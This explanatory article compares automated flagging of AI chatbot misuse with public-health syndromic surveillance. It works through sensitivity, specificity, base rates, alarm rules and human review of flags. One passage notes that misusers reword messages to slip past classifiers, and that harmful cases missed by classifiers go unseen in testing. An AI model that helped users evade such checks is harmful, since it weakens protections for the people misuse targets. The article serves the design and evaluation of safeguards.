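# Sensitivity and specificity in tiered warning systems for AI misuse: the syndromic surveillance model and human review

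## What do sensitivity and specificity mean for spotting AI misuse?

AI misuse means a person using an AI system to harm other people. Companies that run chatbots look for it with automated tests that scan conversations and mark the suspicious ones. These tests miss some harmful conversations and mark some harmless ones. Sensitivity measures how often a test avoids the first mistake, and specificity measures how often it avoids the second. Doctors use the same two measures for blood tests and medical imaging.

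Public health officials face a similar problem. In syndromic surveillance, health departments track signs of illness that are vague but easy to collect, such as the complaints that bring people to emergency rooms, and use slower, more exact tests to establish whether there is an outbreak. An AI company could tier its warnings in the same way, with a quick test for every conversation and a more careful look at the ones it flags.

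AI companies need some arrangement of this sort because of the volume of traffic. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. If each user held only one conversation a week, the total would exceed 170 million a day, nearly all of it harmless. No staff could read that much, but a program that takes little compute can, and it can mark a small share as suspicious. The company must then decide who or what should look at those conversations next.

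### Which harms count

The main kinds of misuse are help with building weapons (especially biological and chemical ones), cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material, planning violence, and influence campaigns, which use fake personas or mass-produced posts to sway public opinion.

Some kinds of misuse are much easier to recognise than others. Software can compare the digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image with those of known abuse material, and a match leaves little doubt. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 of them came from hash matching. A question about how a pathogen spreads, or how to get past a login screen, has no such fingerprint. Nurses, novelists and security engineers ask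 these questions too, and the wording alone often doesn't show what the person intends.

A user who talks about suicide is in danger and is not misusing anything. Companies handle these conversations differently from misuse, mainly by pointing the user to crisis lines. But the tests that detect them work the same way as tests for misuse, and they provide some of the best evidence on error rates in real chatbot traffic.

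### The measures, with one example

Suppose doctors test 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The test gives the right answer for 90 percent of the ill and for 90 percent of the healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Test negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five measures come out of this table. For misuse, read "harmful conversation" for "ill person".

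- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test catches: 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly leaves alone: 8,910 of 9,900, or 90 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the test wrongly marks: 990 of 9,900, or 10 percent. It always equals one minus the specificity.
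- The base rate is how common the disease is before anyone takes a test: 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. Doctors also call it prevalence.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct: 90 of 1,080, or 8.3 percent. Machine-learning papers call it precision.

So a test that is right nine times in ten, for the ill and the healthy alike, produces positives that are wrong eleven times in twelve. The healthy group is 99 times the size of the ill group, and a tenth of a very large number exceeds nine-tenths of a small one. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

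positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the error to reversing a conditional statement. For example, a dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't mean an animal with four legs is likely to be a dog. A vendor's claim that a classifier "catches 90 percent of fraud" describes sensitivity, so a moderator can't tell from it how many of the day's flagged messages are fraud.

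The test is still useful. A positive result raises a person's chance of being ill from 1 percent to 8.3 percent, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.1 percent. The test also cuts the number of people who need a closer look from 10,000 to 1,080, though it misses ten of the hundred who are ill.

### When the harm is rare

The base rate largely determines what share of positives are correct. If the same test were given to a population where one person in ten was ill, half the positives would be correct, but with one ill person in 10,000, only about one positive in 1,100 would be.

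The effect is just as large for text classifiers. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up codes, money or access), it flagged 92.5 percent of the harmful messages and 4.3 percent of the harmless ones. About half the test messages were harmful, so 95.7 percent of the flags were correct. If 1 percent of messages were harmful, the same error rates would make only about 18 percent of the flags correct, or 8.3 percent by Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which allows for the small sample.

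For payment fraud, the service marked none of the harmless English messages. But the test included only slightly more than a hundred of them, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3 percent. At that rate, and with a 1 percent base rate, four in five marked messages would be harmless. Demonstrating a specificity high enough for rare harms takes thousands of harmless examples. All the messages were synthetic, and Tuzhykov chose most of the harmless ones to resemble harmful ones, so everyday traffic might produce fewer errors.

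Evidence from real conversations supports this. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how an automated judge, itself a language model, had rated them. Six conversations, or 1 percent, contained signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The judge had marked all six, plus five of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore 99.2 percent, far better than that of the test in the medical example, but only six of its eleven marks were correct. Its sensitivity was 100 percent, but with only six cases, the true figure could be as low as 54 percent. At a base rate of one in 10,000, which may be too high for something like weapons development, the same error rates would make only about one mark in 85 correct.

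### Moving the threshold

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a result counts as positive. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this choice with 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The score was PSA density, the level of a blood protein divided by the size of the prostate. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages Monaghan and colleagues report.

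| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed (of 499) | Men without cancer spared a biopsy (of 1,663) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 3% | about 2 | about 50 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 16% | 10 | 263 |
| 0.15 | 72% | 57% | about 140 | about 950 |

A higher cut-off spares more men an unnecessary biopsy but misses more cancers, and only a better test can reduce both errors at once.

AI companies can adjust the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The judge in the Ash study rated every conversation four times. Among 10,000 conversations from September 2025, it marked 576 at least once but only 258 at least three times. Stamatis and colleagues required at least three marks for their next batch, which left clinicians with fewer conversations to review.

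The right balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on what happens after a positive result. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* states that sensitivity comes first for a severe and highly contagious disease that needs immediate action, even if the result is less certain, while doctors should want to be sure when treatment can wait or has serious side effects. Both concerns can apply to AI misuse at once, because an attack in preparation needs an immediate response, but calling the police on an innocent person does serious harm.

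Doctors can partly avoid this dilemma by testing twice. Everyone first gets a cheap, sensitive screening test, and those who test positive then get a slower, more specific confirmatory test, as when a laboratory PCR test follows a rapid COVID-19 test. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* calculated that, for 100,000 people of whom 50 are infected, adding the PCR test would cut false positives from 2,999 to 60 but also reduce the number of infections found from 35 to 32. The 15 infected people whom the rapid test missed would never get the PCR test.

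### Where the medical comparison is weaker

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing the right answers. In the prostate example, a biopsy provides them. No comparable test exists for a chatbot user's intentions, so researchers rely on a written rule or expert judgement. Tuzhykov counted a message as harmful if a moderator ought to hear about it. This includes a message from a victim describing a scam in progress, even though the victim isn't misusing anything. The same service would have a different sensitivity and specificity under a rule that counted only the scammers' messages.

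It is risky to assume that a text classifier's sensitivity and specificity are more or less fixed, as Monaghan and colleagues do for medical tests. The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 95.1 percent of perpetrators' messages but only 63.6 percent of reports by third parties, and it did worse on a small set of messages from a language model that had written none of the others. Some people who misuse AI also read about the test and reword their messages, a problem that tests for tumours don't have, so a sensitivity measured on last year's conversations may overstate what the test catches now.

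### What can follow a flag

A flag is a mark that a test puts on a conversation or account. A company can respond by running another automated test, using human review (a trained person reads the conversation in context and decides what to do), or acting against the user.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation, which trained staff then assess using the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time. The staff may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for more detailed review or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's measures include warnings, suspensions and bans, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban, so the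 figure is not a measure of how many people were dangerous.

A signal far too weak to justify punishment can still justify a second look, because the two responses tolerate very different error rates. Discussions of "acting on weak signals" often fail to distinguish between them. Suppose that 8.3 percent of flags are correct, as in the medical example, or about one in twelve. If every flag leads to another automated test, the company runs twelve extra checks for each harmful conversation it finds, which is little extra work. If every flag goes to a person, that person reads twelve conversations to find one harmful one, which is tedious and intrudes on eleven innocent users but may be worth it if the harm is grave enough. If every flag leads straight to a ban, eleven innocent people lose their accounts for each guilty one.

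### Flags and alarms

Health departments mostly work with alarms, which are statistical warnings that a count, such as the number of patients with fever on a given day, is above its normal level. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Utah, for example, a surveillance system compared current patient numbers with those of earlier periods and treated values above the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of ordinary variation) as a cause for concern, according to *Syndromic Surveillance*, a 2026 review. Alarms like this help a limited staff decide what to investigate. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, which describes a widely used American system, warns that its statistical methods cannot establish an outbreak without supporting evidence.

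The error measures also apply to alarms, where they count outbreaks instead of people. *The early warning and response systems in Syria* defines sensitivity as the ability of an alert threshold to detect true outbreaks. The base rate is the share of days or weeks with an outbreak. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a 2026 meta-analysis, put it at 36 percent on average, with single studies ranging from 6 to 95 percent.

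Suppose an emergency department usually sees 40 patients a day with fever and cough, and one day 70 arrive, setting off an alarm. The alarm concerns the 70 as a group. Officials can telephone the hospital or ask for laboratory tests without suspecting any patient of wrongdoing. If the alarm is false, it has mostly wasted the officials' time. But an AI company that flags a conversation has singled out a person from the start, and a reviewer who opens the conversation reads what that person wrote. A good record for syndromic surveillance would therefore be evidence for counting, but would not by itself justify reading individuals' conversations.

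Neither signal can replace the other. After an alarm about a jump in phishing requests, reviewers still have to work out which requests are criminal. They also can't tell from a flag on one request whether phishing is increasing. Ten flags in a day could be the usual number or ten times that, and reviewers would need a record of earlier days to know which. AI companies could build this record from the flags they already produce, but the enforcement that OpenAI describes starts from a single conversation or account.

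## How does syndromic surveillance turn vague symptoms into an investigated alarm?

Syndromic surveillance relies on information that exists before a doctor has made a diagnosis. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, a guide by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses laboratory data to explain how this differs from traditional surveillance. In traditional surveillance, a laboratory that confirms a dangerous infection reports it to the health department. The number of tests doctors order is only an indicator, but it can rise while the results are still unknown. Calls to nurse helplines, sales of cold remedies, absences from school and the complaints of emergency-room patients are indicators too. Health departments check these figures at least once a day, hoping to find an outbreak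 before laboratories and doctors report it.

### Origins, and the US programme today

In 1998, public health staff in England's West Midlands began tracking calls to a telephone health line, mainly to spot influenza, as Smith, Jones and colleagues recount in *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (2025).

In the United States the main worry was a biological attack. One team, at the Walter Reed Army Institute for Research, was looking for outbreaks in records of military clinic visits. Another, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, was using data from emergency rooms, doctors' offices, pharmacy sales and school absences. The teams joined forces shortly before 1 January 2000 because they feared an attack around that date. Together they built ESSENCE, and its developers, Burkom and colleagues, tell its history in *Electronic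 Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military installed ESSENCE in all its treatment facilities worldwide. New York City's health department set up its own system that autumn. By 2003 about 100 state and local health authorities were doing some form of syndromic surveillance, according to Sosin and DeThomasis in *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance*.

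The CDC began a national system, BioSense, in 2003. In 2014 its National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP) adopted ESSENCE as the standard tool for analysing BioSense data. By then health departments were using such systems for much more than bioterrorism. They have since tracked opioid overdoses, the effects of wildfires, and carbon monoxide poisoning after hurricanes.

The National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP) now covers 85 percent of US emergency departments, according to CDC's *About NSSP*. That is up from 78 percent in May 2024, the figure in CMU Delphi's *National Syndromic Surveillance Program Emergency Department Visits*. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a target of at least 86 percent by the end of 2026. More than 7,500 health facilities contribute, and the programme receives over 10.2 million electronic messages a day.

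The CDC has lost staff over the same period. Crosier's *When Public Health Is Torn Apart* (2025) reports that about 1,300 employees received dismissal notices in October 2025 and that the agency withdrew about 700 the next day. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* reports a third fewer public health program specialists across the federal government by February 2026. Neither source gives a figure for the surveillance programme. Still, coverage measures only how much data comes in, and alarms are of little use without staff to investigate them.

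### From complaint to count

Suppose a woman goes to an emergency room with a cough and a fever. A staff member types the reason for her visit into a free-text field called the chief complaint. The hospital adds it to a file with her age, sex, home postcode and time of arrival, and sends the file to the health department. When Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) studied New York City's system in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, 51 emergency departments, which handled about 98 percent of the city's emergency visits, were sending these files every day.

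A program then sorts each visit into a syndrome, a group of related complaints such as "respiratory", "vomiting" or "influenza-like illness". It looks for keywords such as "cough", "sore throat" and "fever". It must handle misspellings and abbreviations, and must not count "no fever" as a fever. ESSENCE's program gives each term a positive or negative weight. Earlier versions relied on diagnosis codes, but hospitals assign those late and partly for billing.

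The sorting makes mistakes, as any cheap test does. A patient with a heart problem may complain of breathlessness and be counted as a respiratory case. These mistakes matter less than they would in a test meant to identify individuals, because the health department compares daily totals. If the program misses a fifth of influenza patients every day, it lowers today's count and earlier counts by about the same proportion, and a sharp rise still stands out. Mistakes that vary from day to day are more dangerous. A hospital that introduces a new form, or a pharmacy that cuts the price of cough medicine, can cause a jump in the figures without any rise in illness.

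By Wednesday morning, the woman's visit is included in a daily count. In 2010 and 2011, New York's emergency rooms had an average of 793 respiratory visits and 144 diarrhoea visits a day. The daily count for influenza-like illness ranged from 51 to 555. With counts varying so widely, officials would miss a few dozen extra patients if they compared each day with the whole two years. They need a baseline, an estimate of what is normal for that day.

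### When is a count too high?

The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) estimates the baseline from very little history. Its simplest rule, C1, uses the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous seven days) ÷ standard deviation of those seven days

The standard deviation measures how much the counts vary from day to day. C1 raises an alarm when the result is above 3, according to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*.

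For example, if an emergency room saw 20, 22, 19, 21, 23, 18 and 24 patients with fever and cough over the last seven days, the mean is 21. The squared differences from the mean add up to 28. Dividing that sum by six (one less than the number of days) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.16. If 28 patients arrive today, C1 is (28 − 21) ÷ 2.16, or 3.24, which triggers an alarm. If 27 arrive, C1 is 2.78, which does not.

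C1 works well for a sudden jump but can miss an outbreak that builds over several days. Each day's extra patients enter the baseline the next day and raise its mean and standard deviation, which makes the outbreak harder to detect.

The C2 rule avoids this by ending its seven-day baseline three days before today, so the two days in between don't count towards what is normal. The calculation and threshold are the same.

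C3 also accounts for several high days in a row. It takes the C2 scores for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the sum is above 2.

In the next table, the emergency room has had two ordinary weeks, each with the seven counts above in the same order, and then an outbreak starts slowly.

| Day of outbreak | Patients | C1 | C2 | C3 |
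|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Second | 27 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 3.02 (alarm) |
| Third | 28 | 1.71 | 3.24 (alarm) | 4.87 (alarm) |

C3 raises an alarm on the second day and C2 on the third. C1 raises none, and its score falls on the third day even though more patients arrive. But C3's greater sensitivity also makes it more prone to false alarms. Three days in a row with 25 patients would set it off, and 25 is only one more than the busiest day of an ordinary week. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* explains that the EARS software labels C1, C2 and C3 "mild", "medium" and "ultra", in order of increasing sensitivity.

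All three rules also raise alarms by chance. Seven days of counts give only a rough estimate of the true mean and standard deviation. If daily counts were independent and followed a bell curve, C1 would exceed 3 about once every 65 days with no outbreak. That is tolerable for one series, but health departments divide their data by syndrome, age group and district, and a department with 100 series would get one or two chance alarms a day. ESSENCE has a method to limit the expected share of alerts that are false, and users can restrict the list to the series that matter to them.

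With a short baseline, a department can start monitoring almost at once, even for a complaint that nobody tracked before. A short baseline also helps when older data are no longer a good guide. *Early warning system using primary health care data*, a study of Brazil after the COVID-19 pandemic, used EARS because patient numbers before and after the pandemic differed so much. But a week of data can't show whether a rise in coughs is unusual for November. England's system therefore has two kinds of alarm, one for activity that is unusual for the time of year and one for activity that has risen recently.

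Local departments also adjust the rules. Mathes and colleagues adjusted for the total number of emergency visits, since a busy day raises the count for every syndrome. They also raised the minimum standard deviation that C2 could use from 0.2 to 1. Without that change, a single patient could set off an alarm after a week with no cases, because one case would be 5 standard deviations above the average.

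### How epidemiologists handle an alarm

The UK Health Security Agency runs England's system with a team of about ten people. Its predecessor, Public Health England, was unusual in writing down its procedure for judging alarms. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues say in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (2019) that most systems they know of rely on expert opinion and leave the process largely undocumented. They studied the records of 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015.

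An analyst looks at each alarm first and gives it a score from 0 to 3 on four points:

- how far the count is above normal
- whether the same alarm has gone off recently
- whether other data sources, such as helpline calls and doctors' appointments, show the same rise
- whether the rise runs against the national trend

If the total is high enough, the analyst usually brings in a consultant epidemiologist, a senior specialist in how diseases spread. The consultant considers whether the rise is out of season, whether the cases cluster in one area or age group, and whether patients are more seriously ill than usual. The outcome is "Alert", "Monitor" or "No action". An Alert means the team tells public health colleagues about a possible threat.

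Very few alarms reach the second stage. The records contain second-stage answers for only about 570 alarms, or roughly five a week. The team issued 62 Alerts, about one for every thousand alarms, and chose to monitor 380 more. Analysts have to spend time on around 100 alarms a day at the first stage, but the consultant sees very few of them.

Analysts do not go by the score alone. Alarms that ended in an Alert had an average first-stage score of 6.8 out of 12, compared with 5.0 for those that ended in no action, but some low-scoring alarms also became Alerts, and a rigid cut-off would have missed them. Analysts can also call in the consultant because of a conversation with colleagues in the field. If a rise on the chart looks odd to them, they sometimes add an event that set off no alarm.

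Lake and colleagues tested whether software could learn to make these decisions. Their preferred program identified 32 of the 62 Alerts. It was better at separating alarms that needed some response from those that needed none, finding 83 percent of the Alerts and Monitors combined. They concluded that the consultants used knowledge that wasn't in the database, such as awareness of other threats, and that software should advise the staff without replacing them. But they treated the consultants' decisions as the correct answers, so the study can't show that those decisions were right. Nobody knows how many of the 62 Alerts concerned a real outbreak or how many outbreaks were among the dismissed alarms.

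Sosin and DeThomasis describe a range of responses to an alarm, from doing nothing to a full investigation with new data. Between these extremes, staff who take an alarm seriously can check the data for errors, look for a pattern in the records grouped under the syndrome, see whether the extra cases share an age group or neighbourhood, and compare other sources. They can also ask the affected hospitals to send their next reports early. If they still find no harmless explanation for the rise, they can telephone doctors and ask them to take specimens for laboratory tests. It makes sense to start with the simplest checks, since a hospital sending the same file twice can create a rise that looks like the start of an epidemic.

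People therefore review the alarm before they review any patient. The English analysts work with anonymised daily totals, and all four of their questions are about the count, so they do not decide whether the woman with the cough is ill or whether she has influenza. Nobody has a reason to look at individual records unless the alarm passes this review, and most alarms don't.

Health officials sometimes make an exception and follow up a single case. Sudden limp paralysis, a sign of polio, is so rare and serious that one patient is enough to start an investigation. In 2018 the health department of Maricopa County, Arizona, searched emergency records for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous tick-borne infection, and flagged one child. Officials contacted the hospital, which reversed a potentially fatal decision about the child's medication.

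Buehler and colleagues explain that this approach would not work for bioterrorism in general because the early symptoms of the likely diseases are common and have many possible causes. Among flags on AI conversations, a hash match is a specific sign, like the limp paralysis, while a question about pathogens is as ambiguous as a cough.

### Timeliness

A surveillance system with excellent sensitivity and specificity is still useless if its alarm comes after everyone has fallen ill. Buehler and colleagues, whose framework the CDC published in 2004, therefore add a third measure, timeliness, which they define as the time from people's exposure to a disease until officials begin to respond.

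They divide this period into steps because a single total would not show where the delay occurs. After exposure, the patient develops symptoms and then acts on them, for example by buying medicine or going to hospital. The shop or hospital records the action, processes the data and sends them to the health department. The department's software sorts and analyses the data and raises an alarm. Officials then decide to investigate and, if they confirm an outbreak, intervene.

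Suppose people breathe in a harmful germ on Monday. They feel ill on Thursday, buy cough medicine that evening and go to hospital on Saturday. The alarm goes off on Sunday, the investigation starts on Monday and doctors begin giving antibiotics on Tuesday, eight days after exposure. The NSSP's figure of 24 hours covers only the time between the hospital visit and the arrival of usable data. Halving it would save 12 hours. Tracking medicine sales could save up to two days, but the signal would be vaguer because people buy cough medicine for many reasons. No surveillance system can shorten the three days before the first symptoms.

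Human review also takes time. If alarms wait over a weekend for an epidemiologist, the delay can cancel out the time the software saved. Buehler and colleagues warn that interpreting the output of several surveillance systems at once can have the same effect.

### Measuring sensitivity and specificity for outbreaks

To calculate a surveillance system's sensitivity, officials need another good source of information about the outbreaks it missed. Buehler and colleagues suggest capture-recapture, which uses two independent sources. Suppose the surveillance system finds 20 outbreaks in a year and doctors' reports reveal 15, with 10 outbreaks on both lists. The system found 10 of the doctors' 15, so its sensitivity is about 67 percent. If it found the same share of all outbreaks, there were about 30, and both sources missed five. The estimate fails if the two sources tend to miss the same outbreaks,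 as they might when few people with the disease see a doctor.

The framework recommends positive and negative predictive value and gives less weight to specificity, the share of outbreak-free days without an alarm. The predictive values are closer to what an official on duty wants to know. Negative predictive value is the chance that there is no outbreak when the system is silent. It matters because governments often use surveillance to reassure the public, for instance during an Olympic Games. But when outbreaks are rare, a high negative predictive value is easy to achieve. If there is an outbreak on one day in a thousand, a system that never raises an alarm has a negative predictive value of 99.9 percent. Buehler and colleagues therefore say that a system meant to reassure people should have been shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out.

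All of these measures depend on what counts as an outbreak. According to the framework, confirming one is a judgement based on how severe and contagious the disease is, how sure doctors are of the diagnosis and whether anything can be done about it. Two health departments could therefore calculate different sensitivities from the same week of data.

Because deliberate attacks are so rare, much of the testing has to use substitutes. Health departments can look at how a system handled ordinary events, such as the start of the influenza season, or add invented cases to real past data and see whether the alarm goes off. Invented outbreaks allow many controlled trials, but they may be tidier than real ones.

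In the early years, few departments collected even basic figures. Sosin and DeThomasis read the 99 abstracts submitted to a national conference on syndromic surveillance in 2003, 35 of which were about evaluating a system. Of those 35, only 37 percent reported on the system's alarms, 20 percent addressed timeliness, and none estimated whether early detection had improved anyone's health. Conference abstracts are short and these were not a representative sample, but Sosin and DeThomasis thought every system should at least be able to report how many investigations it had triggered in a month.

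Moving the threshold for an alarm trades sensitivity against specificity, just as moving the cut-off of a medical test does, though a new source of data or a better statistical rule can sometimes improve one without harming the other. Buehler and colleagues do not recommend a single balance, because the threat, the public's concern and the number of available staff all change over time. They say the positive predictive value of an alarm for bioterrorism will stay near zero as long as an attack is extremely unlikely. They expect departments to justify the false alarms partly by the systems' other benefits, including the detection of natural outbreaks and closer contact with local doctors.

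## Has syndromic surveillance caught outbreaks early, and how many false alarms did it raise?

Syndromic surveillance has tracked large epidemics well, such as the yearly waves of influenza and norovirus (a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea), but it has been poor at finding small, local outbreaks. False alarms have been frequent, though the rate depends a good deal on what researchers count as a correct alarm.

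### New York City's record on stomach illness

New York's health department checked its system against outbreaks it already knew about. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, 2005) reviewed every alarm for vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. There were 236 alarms, or about one every four days. Of these, 98 were citywide and 138 were for a cluster around one hospital or postcode.

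Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 came during seasonal epidemics of norovirus and rotavirus. A rise in diarrhoea after the blackout of August 2003 was probably real too, though nobody established its cause. Investigators could not link any of the other citywide alarms, or any of the 138 local ones, to an outbreak. Some of those alarms may still have reflected real outbreaks. The department had written records of only 20 investigations, and hospital charts seldom recorded what a patient might have been exposed to.

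Over the same period, the surveillance system detected none of the 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that the department heard about in other ways and investigated. In 36, few or no patients went to an emergency room, so no algorithm could have found these outbreaks in emergency-room data. In two more, many of the patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the other 11, patients went to the city's emergency rooms, but some chose hospitals outside the system and some arrived over days or weeks. In two outbreaks, triage staff logged the whole group under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not assign to a syndrome.

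One outbreak at a primary school shows how hard it would have been to do better. It affected 150 children, 65 of whom went to a single hospital that was not yet sending data. A doctor there reported it the same day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and ran the software on them. The software raised a local alarm on the first day, for six diarrhoea patients from the school's postcode against an expected 0.2. But staff would probably have ignored this alarm, because 24 of the 138 local alarms had involved a larger excess.

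The software had also weakened the evidence by counting vomiting and diarrhoea separately and by combining children with adults. Counts for school-age children gave stronger alarms on both the first and second days. But when Balter and colleagues simulated daily checks for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, they got 296 alarms a year on top of the 86 or so the department was already receiving.

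Even a genuine alarm was hard to confirm. On 16 and 17 February 2004, 1,803 patients came to emergency rooms with vomiting and 942 with diarrhoea, when the software had predicted 1,487 and 729. Emergency patients have usually gone home by the time an alarm goes off, so the department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics. Specimens came back from ten children, but many were unusable. The state laboratory tested five for viruses and found norovirus in four. The department received the results on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had also pointed to norovirus.

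### Three thousand counties

False alarms may be routine nationally even if each health department rarely has one. In his 2005 essay *Syndromic Surveillance*, the statistician Michael Stoto supposed that every US county ran one system with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, or one false alarm every thousand days. With about 3,000 counties, the country would average about three false alarms a day.

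That comes to almost 1,100 false alarms a year. If terrorists carried out one attack that year and the local system caught it, about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. Stoto also expected each system to follow ten or more series of data, such as separate symptoms or hospitals. Ten series with the same error rate would produce about 30 false alarms a day. Responding to false alarms costs money, and people who do it often become less alert to real ones.

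A health department can reduce false alarms, but each method delays detection or makes some outbreaks easier to miss. Analysing a week of data at once gives a clearer picture but delays the alarm. Combining the counts from all the hospitals in a city smooths out chance variation but can hide an outbreak at one hospital. A system that looks only for fever with a rash will raise few false alarms for smallpox, but it will miss an anthrax attack.

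Staff often wait a day or two after an alarm to see whether the count stays high. Stoto points out that waiting loses some of the speed they bought the system for. Staff also can't tell which patients caused the alarm. If a hospital expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and 55 arrive, investigators have to look into all 55. An AI company would have the same difficulty if its daily count of flagged conversations rose by 10%.

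### Better results in trials

Some trials have produced far better detection rates than New York's. In one that Stoto describes, experts searched 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas and identified eight outbreaks of respiratory illness and seven of stomach illness. Four research teams then ran their algorithms on the same data without knowing what the experts had found. With thresholds that allowed a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best algorithm found all eight respiratory outbreaks. Two teams usually detected an outbreak on its first day, and the other two about three days later. The teams typically found six of the seven stomach illness outbreaks, one to three days after they started.

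The trial's results differ from New York's largely because the outbreaks were chosen differently. The experts in the trial picked outbreaks they could see in the data, whereas New York's list came from outside the system and consisted mostly of outbreaks that had sent very few people to emergency rooms. A test of a misuse classifier can go wrong in the same way. If all the harmful examples come from conversations that an earlier classifier flagged, the test won't reveal the kinds of misuse that both classifiers miss.

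Results were less encouraging when researchers added simulated patients to the flu-symptom counts of a typical city hospital. When they added nine patients over two days, three times the daily average, the alarm had only about a 50% chance of going off. When they added 18 over nine days, the chance was no better than 50% by the ninth day. These results apply outside the flu season. In winter the threshold has to be higher, and an attack that caused flu-like symptoms would be harder to detect. Stoto concluded that the gap between an outbreak the software can barely detect and one that is obvious to everybody may be small.

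A 2017 evaluation in the Solomon Islands, *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, also used simulated outbreaks. The country's algorithm detected 11.8 percent of the small ones and 40.5 percent of the very large ones, with a false alert rate of 10.8 percent.

Evidence is mixed on whether syndromic surveillance detects outbreaks of stomach illness early. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance*, a systematic review of 29 studies, concluded that the method can be effective for early detection, though 24 percent of the studies were inconclusive. *Evaluation of the Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* cites earlier research with results closer to New York's, in which emergency-room data were not useful for detecting these outbreaks early but did help officials follow seasonal norovirus.

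### What share of alarms were correct?

*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, the most recent meta-analysis (2026), puts the average positive predictive value at 36 percent, with a wide confidence interval of 14 to 66 percent. It also estimates that systems detected 91 percent of outbreaks on average, but only 30 percent for Ebola. A single author selected and graded all 34 studies, which cover systems as different as those based on text messages from Yemeni clinics and those based on house calls by French doctors.

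The highest predictive value, 95 percent, comes from Yemen, and without it the average falls from 36 to 26 percent. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports that in 2013 the Yemeni system sent 2,075 alerts, of which staff verified 1,561 as true, a predictive value of 75 percent. Only six of those were confirmed outbreaks, so counting only confirmed outbreaks as correct lowers the predictive value to 0.3 percent. In 2017 staff verified 120,637 of 126,555 alerts, or 95 percent, and the system detected five outbreaks. One large epidemic can set off thousands of alerts, so dividing outbreaks by alerts understates the system's performance. But an official who hears that 95 percent of alerts are true would surely expect 120,000 true alerts to include more than five outbreaks.

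*Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* examined sites run by the Peruvian navy. At one site, the algorithms had, on average, a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent, but only 20 percent of their alarms were correct because real outbreaks were so rare. The site had only one in three years, so the sensitivity figure is based on detecting a single outbreak.

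Many published figures measure how well a flag, such as an ambulance call type, identifies an ill person, rather than how well alarms detect outbreaks. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* reports a New York study in which the call types chosen to indicate influenza-like illness had a sensitivity of 58 percent and a positive predictive value of 22 percent. It also found 12 studies that aimed to detect outbreaks or unusual counts, but only two gave a sensitivity, specificity or predictive value.

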